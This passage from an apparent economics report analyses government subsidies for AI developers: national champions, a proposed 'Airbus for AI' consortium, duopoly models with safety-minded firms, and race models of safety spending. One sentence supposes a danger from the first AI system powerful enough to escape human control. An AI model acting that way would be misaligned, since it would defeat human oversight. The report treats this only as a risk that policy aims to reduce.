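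France's Mistral relies mainly on private investors, but the government has promoted it as a national champion. Mistral has had some success with business customers and much less with the public. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in July 2025, while ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market.

India has pursued a different goal, and its best-known developer, Sarvam, trained models on Indian languages for uses such as health and education. Sarvam had access to about 4,000 subsidised Nvidia chips, while Colossus 2, a single American data centre, has around 550,000 chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

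The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. That is far more than a frontier model costs to train, but much of it went into data centres and foreign companies. The UAE's own Falcon models are not at the frontier. The country had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get American chips. Saudi Arabia plans to spend over $100 billion through a state company, Humain, on similar terms.

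A rough calculation suggests why programmes with modest budgets end up far behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance every eight months. A programme that can afford half of a frontier training run must therefore wait about eight months to match today's best model, and one that can afford a tenth must wait about 27 months. Cheaper chips and copying shorten the wait. But the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a programme with a steady budget falls further behind each year.

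If a national champion succeeds, a foreign company may buy it. Tan and colleagues call this risk foreign capture. Finland's Silo AI trained models on a publicly funded European supercomputer before the American chipmaker AMD bought it in 2024.

### The case for an "Airbus for AI"

If single countries are too small, several could pool their efforts, as France, Germany, Britain and Spain did to build aircraft. Tan and colleagues propose a joint company for countries such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European states. The company would train the main models and sell them under one brand, while a partner in each country would adapt them to local languages and run them in local data centres.

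The argument for a joint company owned partly by its member states is mostly about scale. Each country now pays for its own computers and models, so much of the work is duplicated and none of the models attracts many users. Private firms won't merge unless governments push them to, and governments worry that any merger will end in a sale to an American or Chinese company. A joint company would avoid both problems. Buyers would also gain from another competitor, as airlines did from Airbus.

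Tan and colleagues suggest starting with four laboratories and existing open models, and building demand before paying for a frontier model. This keeps early costs down, but the company does not threaten the leaders until it trains a much stronger model of its own.

Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that real parity would cost about $500 billion over four years, including $275 billion to $300 billion for some three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. Governments would have to provide most of the money at first. Leicht proposes carrying out the plan if access to American AI becomes unreliable enough, but accepts that readers may take it as proof that the idea cannot work.

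The A300 subsidy of $1.5 billion in 1974 would be about $10 billion today, a fiftieth of Leicht's figure. The comparison is a little unfair because the A300 figure is Europe's loss after sales, while Leicht's is total spending, some of which might be recovered as revenue or company value.

Keeping the members together might be harder than raising the money. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual countries investment and guaranteed access to its models if they leave, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Unidata broke up over such an offer, when France preferred an American partner to its European ones. Leicht proposes making members commit most of their money irrevocably. Members would also compete for jobs and data centres, and Tan and colleagues warn that the company's managers must be free to put customers' needs ahead of political favour. Works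 in Progress attributes Airbus's success mainly to its attention to customers.

The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that countries other than the United States and China have little reason to join an AI arms race. It recommends that they secure places in the supply chain, support open models, and use public purchasing and competition policy to avoid depending on a few foreign companies. These measures would cost much less than joining the race, but they would do little to weaken the leaders' position.

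### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier AI, like aircraft manufacturing, has high fixed costs and few leading firms. A subsidised follower could therefore force an AI leader to charge much less without overtaking it, as Airbus did with Boeing. Polsia's move to a cheaper Chinese model is an early sign of this kind of pressure, although nobody has measured how much of the price difference comes from subsidies.

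The biggest difference between airliners and AI is how long a product stays competitive. The A300 didn't sell in large numbers until 12 years after the governments' decision, but it still had many years of sales ahead because a successful airliner stays in production for about 20 years. A top AI model now leads for about three months. By the time a new consortium had agreed on its rules and built its data centres, it would face models several generations better than those it set out to match. A follower that already has teams and customers, such as DeepSeek, can put money to use much faster.

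AI resembles memory chips (DRAM) in that products change quickly and knowledge crosses borders. Experience with one generation of DRAM usually helped little with the next. If the same were true of AI models, neither a leader nor a subsidised follower could expect to stay ahead for long. But AI developers reuse their data, software and research methods, and increasingly use their current models to build the next ones. Leads in AI should therefore last longer than leads in DRAM did, unless rivals can copy the results.

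The shipbuilding evidence applies most directly to cities that give computing vouchers to many small developers, because these vouchers resemble the subsidies that helped new shipyards open. They may increase the number of Chinese models and lower prices, but they are unlikely to produce a developer that can overtake OpenAI or Anthropic. Subsidies that help a few efficient developers expand should be more likely to do so, provided officials can identify them.

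Unlike Chinese AI developers, Airbus could also buy the parts it did not make, including the A300's engines, which came from the American company General Electric. The US government complained about European subsidies but allowed the engine sales, whereas it restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

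## What changes when the subsidised developer cares about safety?

A developer that holds back to avoid causing harm can lose its lead even if its rival gets no subsidy. The effect of a subsidy depends on whether the government paying it shares the developer's concern about harm. A government that cares only about profit pays the developer to stop holding back. A government that shares the concern gives no subsidy to a developer that is leading and very little to one that is behind.

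Suppose a firm in the two-firm model has a safety objective and counts a harm of h for each unit it produces. It then chooses its output as if it faced a tax of h per unit. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

### A cautious leader

A cautious leader knows that the follower will make (12 − q₁)/2, so it chooses the output that maximises

q₁ × (12 − q₁)/2 − h × q₁.

The answer is q₁ = 6 − h, and the follower then makes 3 + h/2.

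| Harm the leader counts per unit | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |

The first unit of caution lowers the leader's profit by only 0.5. At h = 2 the lead is gone, and at h = 3 the leader earns less than the follower.

The cautious firm still gains by moving first. If both firms chose at the same time, it would make 2 units and earn 10, compared with 13.5 when it moves first. The advantage of moving first is therefore 3.5, more than the 2 that a pure profit-seeker gains. The firm loses its lead by being cautious, but moving first becomes more valuable because its rival expands even further if it doesn't.

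When the leader wanted only profit, its government did best by paying nothing. When the leader also cares about safety, a profit-minded government has a reason to pay, because it wants an output of 6 and its firm makes only 3. A subsidy of s per unit raises the leader's output to 6 − h + s, so the best subsidy is exactly h, here 3. The government spends 18, its national payoff rises from 13.5 to 18, and the subsidised firm behaves as if it had no safety objective.

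A government that shares the leading developer's concern about safety subtracts the same harm from the national payoff as the developer subtracts from its own. The developer already produces the amount the government wants, so the government pays no subsidy. The developer could then lose its lead to a subsidised follower if the follower's government cares only about profit.

| Policy towards a leader with h = 3 | Subsidies to leader and follower | Outputs | National payoffs, before counting harm |
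|---|---|---|---|
| Neither government pays | 0 and 0 | 3 and 4.5 | 13.5 and 20.25 |
| Only the leader's government pays, for profit | 3 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both governments pay, for profit | 3 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 8 and 12 |
| The leader's government shares the concern, the follower's wants profit | 0 and 6 | 0 and 9 | 0 and 27 |

In the last row, the follower's government pays 6 per unit and the cautious leader stops producing. The leader was easy to drive out of the market because it already acted as if each unit cost 3 more than it did. The subsidy costs 54, well above the 33.75 that the two firms earn together without subsidies, so a real government would probably pay less. But even a smaller subsidy reduces a cautious leader's output by a larger percentage than a careless leader's.

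### A cautious follower

Now suppose the leader wants only profit and the follower counts a harm of 3 per unit. Without a subsidy, the follower barely takes part.

| Follower's government | Subsidy per unit | Outputs of leader and follower | Leader's profit | Follower's national payoff | The same payoff after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | 0 | 7.5 and 0.75 | 28.1 | 2.8 | 0.56 |
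| Shares the concern | 1 | 7 and 1.5 | 24.5 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| Wants only profit | 7 | 4 and 6 | 8 | 12 | −6 |

A profit-minded government pays 3 per unit of output to offset the follower's caution, plus the usual 4 to make the leader cut back. Both developers produce the same amounts as when the follower had no safety objective, so the follower still overtakes the leader, but the subsidy costs 42 in total instead of 24.

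A government that shares the developer's concern about safety still offers a subsidy, because the subsidy makes the leader cut its output, and only the government can cause that cut. But it pays just 1 per unit, and the leader keeps its lead. In general, the best subsidy per unit is 4 + h for a profit-minded government and 4 − h for one that shares the concern. The leader stays ahead whenever the shared concern is above 0.8 per unit.

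The funder's aim matters as well as the developer's concern for safety. If a state fund backs a careful follower to win market share, the subsidy will tend to make that developer less careful.

### When one developer is safer than the other

Harm per unit of output may also differ between the leader (e₁) and the follower (e₂). Subsidising the safer firm displaces some of its rival's output but also raises total output, so total harm can rise or fall.

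Hamada's formulas give the size of each effect. A subsidy of 1 per unit to the leader raises its output by 1 and lowers the follower's by 1/2. Total harm changes by

e₁ − e₂/2,

which is negative only if e₂ is more than twice e₁. A subsidy of 1 to the follower raises its output by 3/4 and lowers the leader's by 1/2. Total harm then changes by

3e₂/4 − e₁/2,

which is negative only if e₁ is more than one and a half times e₂.

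| Subsidy | Harm per unit, leader and follower | Outputs before and after | Total harm before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to the leader | 1 and 1.5 | 6 and 3, then 8 and 2 | 10.5, then 11 |
| 2 to the leader | 1 and 3 | 6 and 3, then 8 and 2 | 15, then 14 |
| 2 to the follower | 1.2 and 1 | 6 and 3, then 5 and 4.5 | 10.2, then 10.5 |
| 2 to the follower | 2 and 1 | 6 and 3, then 5 and 4.5 | 15, then 14.5 |

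The threshold is lower for a safer follower than for a safer leader because each unit the follower adds displaces two-thirds of a unit of the leader's output, while each unit the leader adds displaces only half a unit of the follower's. If the firms choose output at the same time, the threshold is two for either.

As long as both firms keep producing, these thresholds are the same whether or not the firms take the harm into account. They change with how closely the products compete. If a unit sold by the rival lowered a firm's price only half as much as a unit of its own, the thresholds would be 4 for a safer leader and 3.75 for a safer follower. If a chip shortage rather than demand limits the rival's output, a small subsidy displaces none of that output and only adds to the harm.

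A leader that counts the harm from both firms produces 6 − e₁ + e₂/2. If both products cause 3 units of harm per unit of output, it produces 4.5, compared with 3 if it counted only its own harm, because the rival would make up some of any output it gave up. If the rival's product is twice as harmful as its own, the leader produces 6, the same as a firm that cares only about profit, and if the rival's is more harmful still, it produces more than that. Anthropic has defended its own work at the frontier with a similar argument, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers in front.

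In the model, the argument works only for a leader, because a follower chooses after the leader has committed and so displaces nobody by expanding. The argument also depends on an estimate of how dangerous the rival is, made by a company that benefits from a high figure. There is no agreed measure of harm per unit of AI output, and "more than twice as harmful" is a hard standard to meet when the two developers use similar methods.

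### If harm does not rise in step with output

Suppose instead that harm rises with the square of a firm's output, so that the largest systems do disproportionate damage. Each extra unit then does more harm the larger the firm already is. Starting from outputs of 6 and 3, a subsidy to the leader reduces total harm only if the follower's product is more than four times as harmful at the same scale. A small subsidy to the follower reduces total harm even if the two products are equally harmful. In that case, a subsidy of 1 lowers harm from 45 to about 44.3, but a subsidy of 2 raises it to 45.25.

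If the danger comes only from the most capable system in the world, it depends on the larger of the two firms' outputs. A subsidy of 2.4 per unit to the follower then reduces the danger most, because it brings both firms' output to 4.8. At 4 per unit, the follower makes 6, as much as the leader made without the subsidy, so the danger is as great as before but comes from a different country.

Some harm happens once, at release. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot recall them, however few customers it has. Subsidies that move output up or down make no difference to this kind of harm unless they change whether someone releases the model at all. Precautions can be like this too. If testing costs a developer a fixed 10 per model, whatever the scale of its sales, a leader still makes 6 units and just earns 8 instead of 18. (Developers can also buy safety with compute that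 they would otherwise spend on capability, which needs a different model.)

### Owners who gain by giving up on profit

So far caution has cost the firm money. Economists have known since the 1980s that a firm can also make money by pursuing a goal other than profit, if doing so changes what its rivals do. John Vickers, Steven Sklivas, and Fershtman and Judd (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, 1987) all studied owners who choose what to reward their managers for. *Managerial delegation theory revisited* calls their conclusions paradoxical, because owners who want only profit tell their managers to pursue something else.

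In Fershtman and Judd's model, each owner pays its manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue. A manager rewarded for revenue ignores part of the cost of production and so produces more. The rival's manager sees this and produces less. The contract therefore has the same effect as the government subsidy in Brander and Spencer's model, a parallel that Fershtman and Judd draw themselves.

In the two-firm example, if both owners choose their contracts freely, each manager behaves as if a unit cost 2.4 less than it does. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. These are exactly the outputs and national payoffs that resulted when both governments paid their best subsidies. As with the subsidies, both owners would be better off if neither used such a contract.

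A reward for sales is the opposite of a safety objective and works like an h of −2.4. When developers compete on output, owners therefore have an incentive to appoint people who will expand faster than profit alone would justify, and an owner who appoints someone cautious gives up income. This incentive weakens as the number of firms grows, and when owners are unsure how the two firms' costs will compare.

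Competition on price reverses this, as it did for subsidies, and owners then reward managers for restraint. In the earlier example of price competition, a firm that counts a harm of 3 per unit sets the same price as it did under a tax of 3, but keeps the money it would have paid in tax. Its profit rises from 16 to 18, but it loses its lead to its rival, which earns 25 and takes the larger share of the market.

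Albuquerque and Cabral (2022), in *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*, apply the same reasoning to mission statements. In their theory, shareholders who care only about the firm's value commit it to a broader mission because the commitment changes behaviour in the industry in ways that benefit them.

A firm that already leads has less use for such a device. Garcia, Leal and Lee (2020), in *Competitive CSR in a strategic managerial delegation game with a multiproduct corporation*, find that both firms adopt a social goal if they choose output at the same time, but only the follower does if one firm chooses first. The leader's owner has nothing to gain from adopting one, just as the leader's government had nothing to gain from a subsidy. Balboa and colleagues point out that owners who can also link pay to the rival's profit reach the same outcome whether the firms compete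 on price or on output. A subsidy, by contrast, depends only on the home firm's own output, so a government has to know how the firms compete.

### Socially responsible firms

In many models of socially responsible firms, the firm gives weight to its customers' benefit rather than to safety, which makes it produce more.

Cho, Lee and Hoang (2019), in *Corporate social responsibility and strategic trade policy*, model a home firm that values consumers' gains as well as its own profit, and a profit-seeking foreign firm. Both sell in the home market, where the government taxes imports. The more weight the home firm gives to consumers, the lower the best tariff, because the firm is already doing part of the government's work. The weight, which is 1 when the firm values consumers' gains as highly as its own profit, also affects who leads. Below 0.8, both firms choose to move at the same time.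 Above 0.8, one leads and the other prefers to follow, and either firm could be the leader.

A simple safety objective does not have this effect. With h = 3, the cautious firm's profit less harm is 4.5 if it leads, 4 if both choose together and about 0.6 if it follows. Its rival also prefers to go early, so both do, and neither leads. Buccella, Fanti and Gori (2025), in *The Role of Technology in an Endogenous Timing Game*, suggest that whether one firm leads depends on costs. Two consumer-friendly firms always move together if their costs per unit are constant, but one of them may lead if each extra unit costs more than the last. AI developers' costs probably rise in this way when chips are scarce.

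In a version where only one firm has rising costs, that firm can become the leader and still earn less than the follower. In *Environmental corporate social responsibility under price competition and the second‐mover advantage*, Park and Lee (2023) find that when firms with environmental goals compete on price, the one with the weaker commitment sets its price first.

AI developers often say they aim both to spread the benefits of AI widely and to avoid harm. The first aim favours producing more, and the second favours producing less. Garcia, Leal and Lee (2019), in *Endogenous Timing with a Socially Responsible Firm*, study a firm with both concerns, where the harm is pollution. The firm can be more or less aggressive than a profit-seeking rival, depending on the weight it gives each concern. In the two-firm model, a leader that counts a harm of 3 per unit but also a benefit to users of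 2 acts as if it counted a harm of only 1 (h = 1), so it makes 5 units and stays ahead. A developer could therefore state a sincere concern about safety and still behave almost exactly like one that has none.

### When one government controls the whole market

Related work studies "mixed" markets, in which a publicly owned firm competes with private ones. Poyago-Theotoky (2001), in *Mixed oligopoly, subsidization and the order of firms' moves*, proved that under the best per-unit subsidy, output, profits and welfare are the same whether the public firm moves at the same time as its private rivals, it moves before them, or all firms, public and private, maximise profit. Myles (2002), in a paper with the same main title, extended this result to almost any demand and cost conditions, provided the firms can make a profit at the best outcome.

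Suppose that all the buyers in the two-firm model live in the same country as both firms. The best total output is then 12, where the price just covers the cost of production. A subsidy of 6 per unit makes each of two profit-seeking firms produce 6. If firm 1 is instead a public firm that maximises the country's welfare, and firm 2 receives the same subsidy, firm 1 also produces 6. Moving first would not change its choice, because the subsidy already brings total output to the level it wants.

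A government that sets the right subsidy for each firm also doesn't need the firms to care about safety. Suppose each unit causes harm of 3, so the best total output is 9. A subsidy of 1.5 per unit gets 4.5 units from each of two profit-seeking firms. If firm 1 also takes the harm into account, the government can raise that firm's subsidy to 4.5 per unit and get the same output from both.

The result does not hold if a private firm leads. Scrimitore, in *Quantity Competition vs. Price Competition Under Optimal Subsidy in a Mixed Duopoly*, models a state-controlled firm that pursues a mix of welfare and profit and competes with a private firm selling a slightly different product. The size of the state's share makes no difference when the two firms move at the same time, but when one moves first, a common subsidy achieves the best outcome only if the state-controlled firm is wholly public.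 A government could avoid this problem by subsidising the leader and the followers at different rates, according to *Stackelberg mixed oligopoly with asymmetric subsidies*.

Frontier AI is far from meeting these conditions. No single government sets the subsidies for both American and Chinese developers, and each country's government tends to ignore harm to the other. The models do show that a developer's safety objective matters most where governments cannot or will not put a price on the harm.

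### Can anyone believe a safety mission?

A leader that counts a harm of 3 per unit earns 13.5. An investor who took control and dropped the safety objective could raise that to 18, a third more, so the developer is worth more to a buyer who would abandon the objective than to one who would keep it. Price competition removes part of this temptation because the safety objective raises profit from 16 to 18. But once the rival has settled on its higher price, the firm could still gain by dropping the objective, cutting its markup from 6 to 4.5 and earning 20.25.

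Fershtman and Judd's result therefore holds only if rivals know what the manager is working towards and the owner seldom changes it. A mission statement meets the first condition only in part, because rivals can read it but cannot see how the developer weighs it against revenue. Fershtman and Judd suggest that an owner can also hire people with a known inclination, which may be more convincing than a bonus formula. A chief executive who has held back a product before is better evidence of the developer's priorities than a mission statement, as long as the board keeps them in the job.

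The second condition depends on the company's legal structure. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they are the ones who would profit if the company dropped its mission. A company can also give up its benefit corporation status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

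Both companies have added further protection for their missions. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board. Delaware's attorney general also required directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Anthropic created a trust in 2023 whose members have no financial stake in the company and can eventually elect most of its directors, though a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. These rules make a mission harder to abandon, but a board could follow all of them with an h close to zero, so h cannot be inferred from them.

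Outside shareholders need not be hostile to safety. *Externalities, Monopoly and the Objective Function of the Firm* (Milne and Kelsey, 2005) shows that a firm that follows the preferences of its shareholders or other stakeholders does less harm to others than one that maximises profit, because some of those people suffer the harm themselves. But a small stake has little effect. Suppose a firm averages its owners' concerns in proportion to their shares. If the US government took the 5% stake in OpenAI that the company has discussed and counted a harm of 3 per unit, while the other owners counted none, h would be 0.15, and a leader would make 5.85 units instead of 6. The leader would lose its lead only if owners of two-thirds of the shares counted a harm of 3 per unit.

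State ownership might even weaken a developer's safety mission, because a profit-minded government that wants to cancel its firm's caution could do so through a board seat, without paying a subsidy. State funds that hold shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot could push the companies toward less caution or more, depending on whether Beijing worries more about falling behind or about accidents.

Subsidies also give developers a reason to exaggerate their caution. A profit-minded government pays a cautious leader h per unit, so a leader that cares only about profit could claim an h of 3. With that subsidy, it would expand to 9 units and earn 40.5, compared with 18 if it were honest. Net of the subsidy, the country would gain 13.5 instead of 18. A government can avoid this by fixing its policy before the firm announces its goals. Xu, Su and Lee (2025) find in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility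 and Tariff Policies* that early commitment also works better for tariffs. When a home firm has a social goal, the government sets a lower tariff and the firm adopts a stronger goal if the government commits in advance than if it decides afterwards.

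## Which developer should be subsidised if the aim is safety?

A government that cares mainly about safety should not automatically subsidise the most careful developer. Cheap compute for that developer can push its rival to cut corners on safety, which may add more risk than the subsidy removes. In the model that addresses the question most directly, small subsidies can raise the risk of disaster, even when they go to the more careful developer. Subsidies that depend on how a developer behaves seem better in theory, but they require someone to check that behaviour.

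### A race with a safety tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers racing for a single prize. Each developer buys compute at a price of r per unit and splits it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). The split determines how well its system performs, p, and how safe it is, s:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents β and α measure how well each kind scales with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, the developer needs four times the compute to double the result.

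The last term in the second equation is the safety tax, the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. If θ is 1.5, a system that performs 1% better is about 1.5% less safe unless the developer spends more on safety. Jensen and colleagues note that θ could be near zero or negative for a product such as a self-driving car, which few people would buy if it were dangerous.

Safety, s, is expressed as odds, so an s of 9 means a 9 in 10 chance of avoiding disaster. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, which is p₁/(p₁ + p₂) for developer 1. The winner gets a prize worth 1. After a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer suffers a loss, d.

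Jensen and colleagues add up the risk in two ways. If any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, two systems that are each 90% safe give an overall chance of safety of 81%. If only the winner can cause one, the chance is 90%. In the first case a developer's expected payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₚ + Xₛ),

where q is its chance of winning and σ is the overall chance of safety. A developer therefore cares about safety only because a disaster would cost it the prize and d. Harm to everyone else does not enter its decision.

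### Cheaper compute for everyone

The first result is that a price cut for identical developers lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. This threshold is 1 if both exponents are 0.5, and 2 if safety scales twice as well with compute as performance does.

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety odds are multiplied by 2 to the power of α − θβ. With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, odds of 4 to 1 fall to about 3.4 to 1, because the extra safety work does not fully offset the extra danger.

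The table shows the outcome once both developers have adjusted their spending, assuming that either can cause a disaster. The values are invented (A = 40, B = 4, d = 1, exponents of 0.5 and a full price of 1).

| Trade-off (θ) | Risk of disaster at full price | Risk at half price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 14.0% | 14.8% |

Risk is lower in the bottom row because developers spend less on performance when performance is so dangerous. The effect of the subsidy is the change within each row.

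Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, which weakly suggests a threshold near 1. General compute subsidies, such as tax relief on servers, could therefore fall on either side of that threshold.

### A subsidy for one developer

A government can also lower the price of compute for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy brings the risk of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, if d is above zero. The subsidised developer gets so far ahead that it no longer has to worry about performance and can use its cheap compute for safety. A small subsidy can instead raise the risk of disaster.

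In the same example, with θ at 1.5 and one developer always paying 1, the discount has to be enormous before it helps much.

| Price for the subsidised developer | Its chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14.0% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 14.2% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 13.4% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 10.4% |

Even a 99% discount reduces the risk by only about a quarter. The unsubsidised developer still has an 18% chance of winning, and its system accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. Shenzhen's programme covers up to half of a company's compute costs, and a discount of that size slightly raises the risk here. The result for very large subsidies is correct as a limit, but it is a poor guide to the effects of any subsidy a government is likely to approve.

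The result also depends on a fixed prize. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not strictly hold if developers valued better AI for its own sake, because a developer with no serious rival would then still have a reason to hurry.

### The stronger developer or the weaker one

Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance from the same compute (B = 8 instead of 4). The stronger developer is usually the leader, so choosing which of the two to subsidise is nearly the same as choosing between the leader and the follower.

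| Who pays half price | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.7% |
| The stronger developer | 15.4% |
| The weaker developer | 16.4% |
| Both | 16.4% |

With θ at 1.5, subsidising the stronger developer is best, though only slightly better than subsidising neither. The subsidy widens the gap, which puts the stronger developer under somewhat less pressure and lets it invest more in safety. Subsidising the weaker developer closes the gap and makes both race harder. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising neither is best when the trade-off is steeper still.

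If θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety even when evenly matched, and the main danger is that the weaker one falls so far behind that it cuts corners. If either developer can cause a disaster, the advice changes, and subsidising the weaker one is better. If only the winner can cause one, subsidising the stronger developer is better for any θ above −1, which covers most plausible cases.

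*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people develop AI less safely when they fall behind. A subsidy that puts one developer further ahead puts the other further behind, so a government has to consider the effect on both.

### The more careful developer

Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is hard to achieve, which in the model means believing A is low. Its rival believes A is high and spends less on safety because it thinks a little is enough.

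Helping the safety-conscious developer is reliably better than helping its rival only if the two beliefs are far enough apart and the winner alone can cause a disaster. The invented numbers below illustrate why. In both cases, a subsidy raises the safety-conscious developer's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and the rival takes fewer precautions to keep up.

| Situation | Careful developer's system is safe | Rival's system is safe | Overall safety if only the winner matters | Overall safety if both matter |
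|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large difference, no subsidy | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 57% |
| Large difference, subsidy | 95% | 45% | 80% | 43% |
| Small difference, no subsidy | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 86% |
| Small difference, subsidy | 95% | 80% | 90.5% | 76% |

If safety depends only on the winner's system, subsidising the more careful developer helps by making that developer more likely to win. The less careful the rival, the larger the gain. If safety depends on both systems, changing the winner brings no gain, because the rival's corner-cutting does as much harm when it loses as when it wins.

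Which case fits AI depends on the danger. A developer that loses the race can still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. But if the danger comes only from the first system powerful enough to escape human control, who wins the race matters most.

A developer may also be safety-conscious because it expects to lose more in a disaster (a higher d), even if it agrees with its rival about how hard safety is. Jensen and colleagues find that, under many conditions, it is then safer to subsidise the less worried developer. That developer responds strongly to competition, so a subsidy eases the pressure on it and lets it spend more on safety. The worried developer loses ground but does not cut corners much, because it still expects to lose more in a disaster. If the worried developer gets the subsidy instead, its rival comes under pressure and takes more risks.

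This reversal does not always occur. In one example, where one developer would lose twice as much as the other in a disaster, helping the less worried developer is safer at every level of the trade-off shown. If safety is instead ten times as easy to produce and performance half as easy, helping the more worried developer is safer when the trade-off is steep.

An official cannot easily tell why a developer has a large safety budget. The developer may think safety is hard, or it may think a disaster would be ruinous, and the two explanations can call for opposite policies. Both kinds of developer still want to win. Jensen and colleagues note that their warning about helping careful developers would not apply to one that cared only about safety.

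### How much weight the model can bear

Jensen and colleagues could not solve most of the model with algebra, so they use a computer program that adjusts each developer's spending until neither developer wants to change it. They accept a claim if it holds for every set of values they test, and they describe these claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results. The threshold for a general price cut has the firmest basis because it follows closely from how safety scales.

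In the model, the race also lasts only one period, and no developer can enter or leave it. In reality, a subsidy might drive out a rival, which would remove that rival's risk, or attract a new rival. The model's developers know each other's abilities and beliefs, and compute is their only input. Its government wants only safety and ignores what the subsidy costs. Since the gains from moderate subsidies are often small or negative, counting even a modest cost would strengthen the case against subsidising.

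The advice that survives best is negative. A government should not assume that a moderate, unconditional subsidy improves safety because the recipient is careful.

### Rewards and penalties

A government could instead pay for safe behaviour, whoever the developer is, or penalise unsafe behaviour. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in a race over many rounds. A safe developer bears a cost and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and advances faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

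Suppose an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Payoffs are averages per round, so finishing sooner raises them in proportion. If the risk is 20%, an unsafe developer averages 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 for every 1 that a safe one would earn in the same position, so the developers are better off taking the risk. If the risk is 50%, an unsafe developer averages only 0.75, and the developers would do better if both were safe.

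But at a 50% risk, each developer is still tempted to be unsafe. Two safe developers can expect half the prize each, whereas an unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes first and takes the whole prize, which works out to 0.75 prizes on average after allowing for speed and risk. Han and colleagues find that private and common interests conflict in this way when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without any incentive.

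Penalties work well when the risk is in the middle range. They slow unsafe developers, and if they are strong enough, they help even when they slow the developer imposing them just as much. But when the risk is low, very effective penalties stop developers from taking risks that would have been beneficial, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

Rewards speed up safe developers and avoid over-regulation, but they help only if the receiver gains more speed than the giver loses. In one example, a reward that adds 3 to the receiver's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's lets safe developers hold out against unsafe ones at any risk above 44%, compared with 78% without the reward. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the level of risk is unknown, and that penalties may be more effective once the risk is known to be high.

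That advice needs adjusting for frontier AI, because a disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed the public, fewer risks would be worth taking and over-regulation would be less of a worry.

The incentives in the model also come from rival developers, although Jensen and colleagues describe them as government taxes and subsidies. Rewards between rivals tend to die out because a safe developer does better if it accepts rewards and never gives any. Government funding for the rewards would remove this problem. In the example, the government would have to raise a safe developer's speed by more than half to put that developer ahead of an unsafe one. If research pace rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's scenario, this would take more than 2.25 times as much research compute.

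Rewards also cost more public money than penalties when both succeed. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company earns 1.4 more per round from unsafe development than from safe development, whatever its rival does, not counting the risk of disaster, which builds up separately. A reward or a penalty of a little over 1.4 would remove that advantage. If two companies then behaved safely for ten rounds, the rewards would cost at least 28, while the government would never have to impose the penalty.

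Incentives that are too weak may achieve nothing. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulates regulators, AI companies and users from 64 different starting points. With a weak penalty, cooperation failed from every starting point, even when a small reward was doubled from 1 to 2. Much stronger incentives allowed it to succeed.

A government can combine the two by offering a benefit that developers are free to refuse. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that races turn out well when developers may choose to make binding safety pledges and face sanctions only if they break them. A compute discount could work the same way. Developers that accepted it would promise certain safety measures and, if they failed to deliver them, repay the discount with a penalty. Jensen and colleagues suggest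 contracts of this kind as a subject for further research.

A developer will accept safety conditions on a subsidy only if meeting them costs less than the subsidy is worth. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that compute subsidies always raise the profit of the company that provides the model, so a government can use them to bargain for safety. But the faster tax deduction on $10 billion of servers is worth only about $0.26 billion, and conditions that delay a major release could cost the developer more than that.

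### Paying only for safety work

A narrower subsidy would make compute cheaper only when developers use it for safety. The example with two identical developers and θ at 1.5 gives the following results.

| Subsidy for both developers | Risk of disaster | Public cost per developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 0 |
| Half price for all compute | 14.8% | 0.08 |
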